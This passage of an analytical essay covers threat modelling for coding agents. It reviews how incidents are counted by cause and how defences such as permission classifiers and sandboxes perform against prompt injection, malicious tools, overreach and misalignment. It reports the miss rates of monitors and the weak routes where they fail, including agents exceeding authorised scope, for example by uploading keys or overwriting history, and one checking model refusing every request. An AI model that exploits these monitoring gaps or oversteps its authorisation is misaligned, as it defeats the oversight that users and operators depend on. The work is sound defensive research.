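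Counting every cause of an incident loses the least information. OWASP's round-up of exploits from the first months of 2026 nearly does this. According to Claw Times (2026), it matches each of eight incidents to both OWASP's list for language-model applications and its list for agents, so the eight incidents have at least sixteen labels between them. Totals should be given as a number of incidents, such as "injection played a part in 5 of 10 incidents", rather than as a share of all labels. If those ten incidents had 18 labels, the share would be "28 per cent injection" (5 of 18), even though injection was involved in half the incidents.

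The best default for a threat model is to count each incident under all its causes and publish the sequence of causes beside the totals, so that readers can apply another rule. Someone who must report a single label should at least state the rule used to choose it.

All three rules depend on analysts agreeing on what counts as one incident. The Cline release has a single entry in the AI Incident Database, with five reports attached. Corgea's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* lists two identifiers for it, one from GitHub's advisories and one that begins with "MAL", the prefix for malicious packages. (Cline maintains that the release delivered no malicious code.) Anyone who merged several databases without removing duplicates could count the release more than once. The AI Incident Database can also lower totals. It groups an incident with an earlier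 one if the causes, harms and AI system are the same, so a hundred near-identical injections against one product might count as a single incident.

### OWASP's incident data

These choices may help explain an odd result in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Automatic classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them to sort by risk. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

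Prompt injection came first, as it had before. On incident counts alone, it would not have made the top ten.

It could still come first because practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the result and incidents 25 per cent. OWASP's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. To see how much this matters, imagine that each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 on both measures, and the final score is

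0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents

On an invented 100-point scale, a risk with 100 from the voters and 0 for incidents scores 75 overall. A risk with 100 for incidents needs more than 66 from the voters to beat it. First place under this weighting is therefore mainly evidence of what practitioners fear.

OWASP attributes the gap to defenders' efforts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". Invicti's article goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences work.

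Good defenses can keep the incident count low, as they do at well-run nuclear plants. But the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection, so it can't by itself support that explanation. The explanation also fits poorly with the rest of OWASP's message, that models will be fooled and the system around them should make this harmless. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. The explanation and Wilson's claim are compatible if injections often fool the model but the surrounding system contains the damage. In that case, the permissions and sandboxes are keeping the count low, and a team without them shouldn't find it reassuring.

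At least three other explanations are possible.

OWASP's wording covers attacks that defenders stopped, but some successful attacks also never reach a database. The victim may not notice, as when an agent's final message shows no sign of the attack. A company that does notice may fix the problem without reporting it, particularly if no customer lost anything. Missing detail could also hide injections. OWASP's classifiers set aside 1,075 records, about 14 per cent, and an injection is harder to recognise in a brief report than a leaked password because somebody must have found the planted text.

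**Labelling by outcome.** Labelling incidents by outcome can hide injections, because several other risks on the list also cover their effects. "Sensitive information disclosure" describes a result. "Excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, such as an agent deleting files because of a planted instruction. Counted by outcome, the ten invented incidents comprise seven stolen keys, two cases of destroyed data and one of altered code. Injection played a part in five of the ten but does not appear in that count. The injection in the Cline release could go uncounted in the same way. The description in Corgea's entry opens with a compromised token and an altered package, so a classifier that saw only that passage would have good reason to choose "supply chain".

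Some sources mostly cover systems other than coding agents. The list covers language-model applications in general, including chatbots that can't run a command. Vulnerability databases are organised around flaws in particular products and versions, which suits a faulty library better than a planted sentence that misled one company's agent. Even collections about agents can mix different threats. OWASP's round-up of early 2026 includes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Claude as a tool. The breach was serious, but it belongs in a threat model with a hostile user and doesn't show how often planted text misleads a well-meaning developer's agent.

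Misinformation shows the opposite gap, since practitioners ranked it near the bottom but it ranked near the top in the incident records. It finished seventh. OWASP argues that a wrong answer now often becomes a wrong action, because software acts on what the model produces. For coding agents, the category would include invented package names and mistaken beliefs about databases. The label has the same weakness as the others, because a false statement that an attacker induced looks like misinformation unless someone traces its source.

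Labelling by outcome probably accounts for a good part of the gap, because the categories clearly overlap, but the published totals cannot show how much. OWASP could find out fairly easily by taking a random sample of the records under excessive agency, information disclosure and supply chain, and having people check each one for planted text. If many of the records contained it, the low count for injection would be partly an effect of the labels. If almost none did, the remaining explanations would be under-reporting, effective defences and a real scarcity of attacks. To tell these apart, OWASP would need data on attempts as well as harm, and public databases mostly don't record attempts.

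## Testing defences separately for each cause

A test can show how often a defence works, because the tester stages every attempt and so knows its cause. The result still depends on which attempts the tester includes and how the tester adds them up.

### From a threat model to a test set

A tester can turn a threat model into a grid, with a row for each cause or route and a column for each harmful outcome, and write at least one test case for every cell. Because every row covers the same outcomes, a difference in results between rows can't come from the choice of outcomes. The tester also needs runs without any attack, because a defence can stop every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything.

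Joos and Pradel built their test this way. They started from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code, and kept 17 of its 25 categories, leaving out those they could not turn into real attacks on a system. Five variations of each category gave them 85 harmful goals. They attempted each goal by four routes, one for each attacker capability in their threat model, which made 340 attacks. During every attack, the agent was working on a real GitHub issue, and hidden tests checked whether it also solved the issue.

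An attack counted as successful only if the harmful effect occurred, such as a changed file or a request that reached the researchers' own server. Judging the model's decisions instead would have missed the harm done by malicious code.

Mistakes and overreach, which this grid leaves out, are harder to stage because a tester can plant a malicious script but not an unprompted error. Testers can instead collect real cases or, as Qu and colleagues did, write harmless tasks that tempt an agent to exceed a limit.

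### What a single average can hide

Without a defence, 338 of the 340 attacks succeeded, or 99.41 per cent. Joos and Pradel's defence, AgentBouncer, checks the operations that a tool requests from the operating system before they take effect. With AgentBouncer running, 36 attacks succeeded, or 10.59 per cent. Very different results could produce that total:

- 9 successes out of 85 on every route, or about 11 per cent each;
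- 36 successes out of 85 on one route, or about 42 per cent, and none on the other three.

In the uneven case, an attacker who found the weak route would succeed about two times in five. The actual results for AgentBouncer were fairly even, but those for some of the other defences were not:

| Defence | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Poisoned environment | Poisoned repository | All attacks | Tasks solved without an attack |
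|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | 5.88% | 89.41% | 0% | 20.00% | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard, on the prompt | 50.59% | 100% | 87.06% | 98.82% | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| Llama Guard, on each tool call | 0% | 12.94% | 15.29% | 17.65% | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| Drift | 34.12% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel | 16.47% | 50.59% | 25.88% | 42.35% | 33.82% | 76.47% |
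| AgentBouncer | 12.94% | 7.06% | 15.29% | 7.06% | 10.59% | 72.94% |

The pattern in each row follows largely from what the defence can inspect.

AgentSpec checks each tool call against fixed rules, but a call to a malicious tool looks the same as a call to a legitimate one. Some malicious-tool attacks failed only because AgentSpec blocked so much ordinary work that the runs never reached the tool. It stopped every poisoned-environment attack with a rule against running Python, which is impractical in a Python project. The rules were also tuned to RedCode-Exec, the source of the attacks, so AgentSpec might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

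Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, stopped about half of the prompt injections when it checked only the opening prompt. The injections in this test arrived in the task description, and checking only the opening prompt could not have caught one in a web page that the agent opened later. When Llama Guard checked every tool call instead, 39 attacks succeeded, only three more than with AgentBouncer. But it refused about 72 per cent of harmless calls in the runs without an attack, and the agent solved one task out of 85.

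Drift makes a plan from the user's task and checks whether each tool call fits it. It has no information about what happens while a tool runs, so it missed every attack that relied on malicious code. In the poisoned environment, its plan even included running the malicious script.

AgentSentinel monitors events inside a running tool, but it reacts after they happen. In 24 attacks the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel stopped the program, and in 37 others part of the damage occurred. AgentBouncer acts in time, but the model that judges each operation may not have enough information to recognise the operation's purpose. Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer were actions that look harmless on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

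The four routes do not exactly match the causes. The malicious tool and the poisoned repository are compromised components, while the poisoned environment combines a malicious script with injected text. A team that tested Drift only against prompt injection would conclude that it stops about two-thirds of attacks and would miss its failure on the other three routes.

The overall rate also gives every route equal weight, because each has 85 attacks, and a company may face a different mix. Suppose 70 per cent of its attacks come through malicious tools and 10 per cent through each of the other routes. AgentSpec's expected rate is then

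0.7 × 89.41 + 0.1 × (5.88 + 0 + 20.00) ≈ 65 per cent

instead of 29. If malicious tools account for only 10 per cent of attacks and each other route for 30, the rate falls to about 17 per cent. AgentBouncer's rate under the same two mixes is about 8 and 11 per cent, so its average is a much safer guide.

Even AgentBouncer's average combines very different success rates for different goals. In 11 of the 17 categories, no attack succeeded by any route. All 36 successes came from the other six categories, which contain 120 attacks, so the success rate in those six was 30 per cent. The differences between its routes are less certain. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 7 to 22 per cent for 11 successes out of 85, and 3 to 15 per cent for 6 out of 85. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the five variations in a category are similar.

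### Miss rates for overreach and data leaks

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier's quick first stage leans towards blocking, and its slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
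|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying but causes more misses. A miss rate is hard to judge without the matching false-block rate, since a developer can usually improve one by letting the other get worse.

Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is about nine. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The interval for the data leaks is about 4 to 7 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 17 and 5.7 per cent.

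The two sets differ in action and origin as well as cause, so comparing them does not on its own show that overreach is harder to catch than deliberate theft. The leaks are synthetic and all involve sending data somewhere it should not go. The overreach cases include deletions and changes to shared infrastructure, and they come from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set omits overreach that nobody noticed.

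Anthropic's review of the misses suggests one way the cause could matter. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asked for a pull request to be cleaned up had not agreed to have its history overwritten. Overreach often begins with a real request that nearly covers the action, while theft usually does not.

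OpenAI's results show how easily a difference in the type of action can be mistaken for an effect of the cause. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested Codex's Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would leave the sandbox. All the dangerous cases were synthetic. Auto-review missed 9.7 per cent of the overreach cases but only 0.7 per cent of the prompt injections. However, the injection figure covers just three kinds of attack: running an outsider's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. According to a footnote, when all the attack categories were included, among them destructive deletions and data tampering, Auto-review caught 90.2 per cent, so it missed 9.8 per cent, almost the same as for overreach.

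Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed the extra cases mainly because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but then the disagreement is about which actions count as harmful and has little to do with the cause.

Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from its classifier, so the classifier never receives text planted in a tool result. Suppose an agent uploads the deployment key in two sessions with identical messages and tool calls, once because of instructions planted in an issue report and once on its own initiative. The classifier's input is the same both times, so its chance of missing the upload is the same. The cause can affect the classifier's miss rate only through differences in the agent's actions and the conversation around them. The cause can still affect how the whole system performs, because a separate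 scan checks tool results for injections.

A fairer comparison would use matched pairs, with the same request and the same harmful action under each cause. Neither company has published one.

### When the user never stated the limit

Independent researchers have measured much higher miss rates for overreach. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three products 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They recorded which actions each product's permission checker blocked:

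| Product | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions missed once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% (11 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% |
| Codex | 7% (6 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 20% (7 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% |

One checker blocked 46 per cent of out-of-scope actions, but it also blocked 37 per cent of permitted ones. Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, so in this test the checkers showed no clear ability to tell the two kinds of action apart.

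The main reason is that the requests did not state the limits. A user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so a careful human approver would also have had to guess. After Yang and colleagues added the limits to the requests, the checkers missed far fewer of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

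These rates therefore don't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who created the 128 tasks, had earlier found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode let through 81 per cent of unsafe actions (95 per cent interval 74 to 87). They attribute the gap to their different workload, in which requests are deliberately ambiguous and permitted and forbidden targets are side by side. Which figure is closer to everyday experience depends on how often real requests are that vague, which is an open question.

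Yang and colleagues also show that a safeguard's miss rate can fall for a bad reason. When they replaced Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus 5.5 refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Repeating a test can change the result too. The same default model judged the same 24 actions on three occasions and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its miss rate ranged from 42 to 67 per cent.

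### What zero successes in 720 attempts supports

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against indirect prompt injection and published the results in August 2026. Each model was tested on 72 scenarios, each run ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83 per cent) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

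Zero successes do not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰. The highest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time is about

3 / 720 ≈ 0.4 per cent

which is the usual 95 per cent upper bound.

But ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate attacks. If a model resists a particular text once, it will probably resist it again. In the extreme case, where all ten runs always come out the same way, there are really only 72 observations, and the bound is 3 / 72, or about 4 per cent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this as a sliding scale between fully independent results and one observation per group. A common approximation for the number of independent attempts is

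720 / (1 + 9ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0.5 would leave about 131 independent attempts and a bound of 2.3 per cent. The test can't show which value is right, because with no successes every run of every scenario agrees.

The appropriate bound also depends on the claim. Ten runs per scenario are quite informative about these 72 scenarios, but a claim about similar, untried scenarios rests on a sample of 72. According to ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on a wider population of similar ones. Neither bound covers an attacker who writes something quite different.

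The result is even weaker evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without its permission checks. With those checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09 per cent. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, and if the attempts are independent, a checker that blocked nothing would have had about a 14 per cent chance (e⁻² ≈ 0.14) of recording no successful attacks across all three models.

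The test is more informative about the safeguards in Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent under Auto-review, so the safeguards prevented about 69 per cent of the successes. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which full access also removes. The 42 remaining successes came from somewhere between 5 and 42 of the 72 scenarios. The difference would matter to an attacker, because a text that works every time is more useful than several that work occasionally.

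Ranking the products by these figures is risky for two reasons. First, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. In the 2025 public competition, CAISI found that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, these attacks may have been a mild test for them. Second, the tested versions date from July 2026, and Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had since updated Auto-review.

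Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside researcher later succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four runs out of five, though the researcher called the samples small. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, notes that the attack was not a classic prompt injection.

### A checklist for reading test results

- **Who chose the attacks, and could they adapt them?** In tests on a 2024 Claude model, CAISI raised the success rate from 11 per cent with the best existing attack to 81 per cent with one developed for that model. A vendor's result is more convincing if outsiders wrote the attacks and kept some of them back while the vendor improved its defence.
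- **Are the cases real or synthetic?** Real cases are scarce, and they include only what somebody noticed. Synthetic ones are plentiful, but they reflect their authors' idea of what an attack or a mistake looks like.
- **What made an action count as harmful?** Yang and colleagues recommend that every report of a miss rate state the labelling rule, the limits given in the requests and the information available to the checker.
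- **Were there harmless controls, and how many?** UK AISI's *CodeIPI*, an injection test for coding agents, reports no false alarms, but it has only 10 harmless samples beside 35 injected ones. Zero out of 10 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26 per cent. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers has a similar gap. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6 per cent, but Anthropic's article gives no matching figures for harmless commands in the study.
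- **How many cases are independent?** Repeated runs and near-identical variations add less information than their number suggests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, makes the same point about repeated answers to one question.
- **Does the figure describe the model, the safeguard or both?** A run with the safeguard switched off helps to separate them.
- **Are there separate results for each cause, with the same outcomes under each?** Apollo Research tested auto mode with three sets of synthetic attacks, covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic published only the combined figure, so a reader can't tell whether all three improved or one of them got worse.

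## Deciding whether to keep the causes apart

Separate tests, records and investigations for each cause take time. A team could skip much of this work by listing the harms it can't accept and limiting what the agent can do, without asking why the agent might go wrong.

### The case for merging

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines *excessive agency* as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It classifies hallucination and prompt injection as triggers, and lists three root causes in the surrounding system: more functions than the job needs, more permissions than the job needs, and too much freedom to act without approval.

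In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant that only needs to summarise a user's email can also send email, and a malicious message gets it to forward private mail to an attacker. A tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented this, even if the malicious message went unrecognised.

Anthropic takes a similar position on Claude Code's auto mode. It lists four reasons an agent might take a harmful action, and the defence for all of them is to block the action. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, but it can still block an upload of secrets caused by planted text, because the user didn't ask for the upload. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overreach and honest mistakes, the two causes it had real examples of, so the claim that it works equally well for the other two is partly an extrapolation.

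The simplest argument for merging the causes is that the damage is the same, which holds when deciding whether to revoke a leaked deployment key but not when deciding which key to revoke first. A leaked key is exposed whatever the cause, so the developer should always revoke it. But the cause affects what further damage is likely. An attacker who planted the request is waiting for the key, while a stranger whose server the model mistook for a test server may never look at the upload. A team with twenty exposed keys and one engineer on duty would want to know which keys went to an attacker so that the engineer could revoke those first.

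A better argument is that the cause is often unknown when a safeguard has to decide. Anthropic's tests give this some support. The agent's messages and the tool results are the best evidence of cause available at that moment, yet the classifier did worse on the overreach cases when it received them. Anthropic suggests that the extra material made the transcript harder to follow and let the agent's account sway the decision. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The classifier therefore needs evidence of what the user authorised, but it can work without evidence of why the agent acted.

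The security company HiddenLayer objects in *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026) that defenders need to understand why an agent did something as well as what it did, because otherwise they can't tell whether it is working as intended or responding to malicious influence. That is a good reason to keep records, but it doesn't show that a safeguard must identify the cause before blocking an upload.

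The cause matters more once the safeguard has blocked something. Auto mode returns the denial to the agent, with the reason, and asks it to find a safer way. It hands over to the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in total, or ends the process if no user is present. This suits an honest mistake, because the denial may correct the false belief. A hijacked model gets more attempts. If each attempt independently had the 5.7 per cent miss rate that Anthropic measured on synthetic data leaks, the chance that at least one of three would get through is

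1 − 0.943³ ≈ 16 per cent

The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one upload will tend to block a similar one. Still, a harness with good evidence of an injection could reasonably stop at the first denial. The argument therefore holds for deciding whether to block an action, but not for deciding what to do next.

Another argument is that no list of causes is complete. Li and colleagues name five kinds of adversary: people who control outside content, suppliers of components, attackers on the network, insiders, and people with access to the user's device. They also include failures with no adversary, such as a recovery mechanism that repeats an action after the system has changed. Neither the network attacker nor the faulty recovery mechanism fits any of the six histories of the leaked key. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *An Approach to Technical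 AGI Safety and Security* that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) do not cover every risk and can overlap.

An incomplete list of causes is a poor basis for protection, because a defence that covers only the listed causes will miss the rest. The list is still useful for other purposes, such as testing, because a tester has to start from particular causes. Lists of harms can have gaps too, but they are usually shorter and easier for the system's owner to check.

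The remaining argument, and the most important in practice, is that limits on privileges work against every cause. This is true of some limits only:

| Limit | If the model uploads the key | If a package uploads it during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's upload tool | Helps, unless the agent also has a general command line | No effect |
| Require approval for uploads | Helps, if the user reads the request | No effect; the user sees only a test command |
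| Keep the key off the machine | Prevents the leak | Prevents the leak |
| Let every process reach only approved addresses | Prevents the leak, unless an approved address accepts anyone's data | The same |

OWASP's phrase about what makes the model malfunction does not quite cover the right-hand column, where the model has not malfunctioned. Only the last two limits apply to both columns, because they restrict the machine and everything that runs on it.

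Strict limits can also keep an agent from doing its ordinary work. Joos and Pradel tested a version of AgentBouncer that had no second language model and denied every operation not covered by a fixed list of 60 permissions. All 340 attacks failed, whatever their route, but the agent solved only 8.24 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 72.94 per cent under the full system, mainly because it could no longer write to the repository. Joos and Pradel suggest that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. Removing a single credential usually interferes much less with the agent's work, since an agent that fixes tests rarely needs the deployment key. The argument therefore holds for limits that apply to every process, provided the agent can still do its job.

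### The case for separating

Unlike accidents, attackers respond to defences. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains the difference with two imaginary computers. A reliable program has to run on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random, while a secure program has to run on Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. The phrase "Satan's computer" comes from Anderson and Roger Needham.

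A model's measured stop rate can fall when the attacker has a larger budget, even if the model does not change. In tests with automated attackers, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but 66 per cent when the attacker had the largest budget. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that training on known attacks is only a partial answer, because the model may not generalise to new ones even in the same scenario.

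The strongest reason for keeping attacks apart from accidents is that past counts predict accidents better than attacks, though this gives no reason to separate mistakes from overreach. Accident rates change too. A new model, harness or type of task can make mistakes more or less common, so last year's count predicts next year's only while the system and its use stay roughly the same. But a team usually has some idea of when its own system changed, and much less idea of when an attacker found a better method.

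A misaligned model is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues group risks by what changes the mitigation, especially by which party has bad intent, and they treat a misaligned AI as an adversary. Mistakes involve no adversary, so they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well as it does for human mistakes. They leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan, which is concerned with harm severe enough to affect humanity, because mistakes rarely cause harm that severe. A leaked key is far less severe, so a team that copied their scope would leave out some of its most likely incidents.

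Different causes also leave evidence in different places. Planted text sits in the agent's context, malicious code shows up in records of processes and connections, and evidence of tampering may exist only at the model's provider. Logging everything is expensive, may capture secrets, and would still miss the provider's training records. A team therefore has to choose its logs before an incident, and it needs some list of causes to guide that choice. This argument applies to investigations, but not to deciding whether to block an action.

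The cause also affects who can fix the problem. A project's maintainers can change who may write to the issue tracker, a registry can remove a malicious package, and a model's developer can retrain it. The company that lost the key may be able to fix only its own permissions, whatever the cause, but a malicious package will stay available to everyone else until someone reports it. Li and colleagues note that attribution is difficult when several agents share the work, because no single component is responsible for the result. The argument for keeping the causes apart still holds in such cases, but it is harder to act on.

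The last argument for separation is that a defence can't rely on a deceived or misaligned model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with an automated attacker that learned from the responses over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary application code, which examined the model's responses before users received them, allowed no leaks, in 15,000 attacks.

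Asking a model to check its own work may be an easy and useful defence against ordinary mistakes. It is much weaker when the text that misled the model is still in its context, and it could be worthless if the harmful result is the model's goal. An analyst who merges these causes might count the self-check as protection against all of them.

The obvious reply is never to rely on the model, and Eisenach and colleagues designed their harness that way. The distinction between causes then matters less. The safeguard that held in the experiment also works the same way whatever the cause, because it only checks what leaves the system. Even Shah and colleagues, who separate the causes, recommend treating a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider, with access controls, logs and sandboxes. Most of these would also limit the damage from an honest mistake.

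So this argument only partly succeeds. It helps a team decide which safeguards to give less weight to for which causes, but the causes largely share a remedy. That remedy also has limits, because finding a known secret in text is easier than judging whether a user wanted a folder deleted.

A safeguard designed to ignore causes can still work better against some than others. AgentBouncer's second model receives the user's task, which an attacker may have influenced. Attacks succeeded 14.12 per cent of the time in the two routes with text injected into the task, compared with 7.06 per cent in the other two. The second model was more likely to accept harmless-looking actions when the injected text gave a reason for them.

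### An attack tree for the leaked key

Numbers make the arguments on both sides easier to weigh. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a diagram with an attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. To open a safe, for example, the attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination or cut the safe open. These are alternatives, so an OR node joins them. Eavesdropping on the combination requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination aloud, so an AND node joins those steps. The analyst gives each branch a value, such as its cost or chance of success, and works upwards to calculate a value for the root.

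For the deployment key, the root is the outcome, "the key leaves the company", and the causes are branches under an OR node. This stretches Schneier's method, because a mistake has no attacker and no goal. Suppose the yearly chances are 4 per cent for injection, 2 per cent for a compromised component, 6 per cent for error (mistakes and overreach together) and 0.5 per cent for misalignment. These figures are invented. If the branches are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

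1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.995) ≈ 12.0 per cent

The same calculation gives the effect of different defences:

| Defence | Injection | Component | Error | Misalignment | At least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| A filter that stops 95% of injections | 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| A shared limit that stops 80% of every branch | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
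| The shared limit, once attackers adapt and it stops only 20% of injections | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| The shared limit, if it stops only errors | 4% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 7.5% |

The filter is excellent at stopping injections, but it removes less than a third of the total risk. The limit is less effective against injections but removes about four-fifths of the total. Even if the limit worked only against errors, it would still reduce the company's risk slightly more than the filter does. This is the strongest argument for merging the causes, but it depends on error being the largest branch.

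However, the total alone is not enough to calculate the last two rows. An analyst who had only the 12.0 per cent total and a stop rate of 80 per cent would predict about 2.4 per cent, and could not tell that attackers might double it.

Keeping the branches separate also helps in deciding whether to buy the filter as well as the limit. If attackers don't adapt to the limit, adding the filter lowers the total from 2.5 to 1.7 per cent. If they do adapt, it lowers the total from 4.8 to 1.9 per cent, a reduction nearly four times as large. This assumes the filter still stops 95 per cent of injections, which is optimistic when attackers are already adapting to the limit.

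### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation assumes that an attacker who fails by one route gives up. Schneier's example of a safe shows why this is too optimistic. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the attacker can switch to another method that costs $60,000. Raising the cost of the bribe by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only $40,000.

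Something similar could happen with the key. Suppose the injections and the malicious packages come from one attacker, who uses whichever route works better. The two branches together then contribute only the higher of their two values, 4 per cent, and the total is 10.2 per cent. With the filter in place, the attacker switches to packages and the total falls to 8.3 per cent, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.5.

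Safety engineers and security analysts have traditionally calculated OR nodes differently. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys 14 methods for analysing accidental failures and malicious attacks together. In a *fault tree*, the diagram for failures, analysts add the probabilities of the branches and subtract their overlap. In an attack tree, they take the highest value, because an attacker will choose the best route. Applying the attack-tree rule to all four branches of the key would give 6 per cent with or without the injection filter. That would treat errors as if they stopped happening whenever an attacker had a better option. Neither rule suits a tree with both kinds of branch, so the analyst has to know which branches are attacks before calculating the probability.

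A shared limit can also fail for several causes at once. A limit that "stops 80 per cent" of attempts might catch four in five on every machine, or it might catch all of them on four machines in five and none on the fifth, where somebody has misconfigured it. The average yearly risk is almost the same, 2.5 per cent in the first case and 2.4 in the second. But in the second case a fifth of the machines still have the full 12 per cent risk, and checking their settings would do more good than buying a stronger limit.

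Some incidents combine causes from different branches. When a model invents a package name and an attacker has registered it, the harm depends on both events, so they belong under an AND node. A tree with one leaf per cause will either leave such cases out or count them twice.

Merging the causes can also hide conflicts between defences. Kolb and colleagues give the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. An analysis that treats failures and attacks alike can't show where protection against one makes the other worse. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge that this approach lets analysts keep their existing tools, and that one may ask whether it matters if a disruption comes from a failure or an attack. Auto mode's retries are a mild example of such a conflict, since they help a mistaken agent recover but give a hijacked one another attempt. A more elaborate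 diagram may not solve this, because none of the 14 methods included a specific way to represent such interactions.

Finally, combining the four percentages into a total of "12.0 per cent" would hide how uncertain they are and how much their evidence differs. A company with a good incident log could estimate its own error rate. Its estimate for injections would depend on what attackers happened to try last year, and its estimate for misalignment would be little more than a guess. Schneier warns that the values in a tree change over time, that the analyst needs to know something about the attackers, and that the analyst may always have forgotten an attack.

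### Which decisions need the cause

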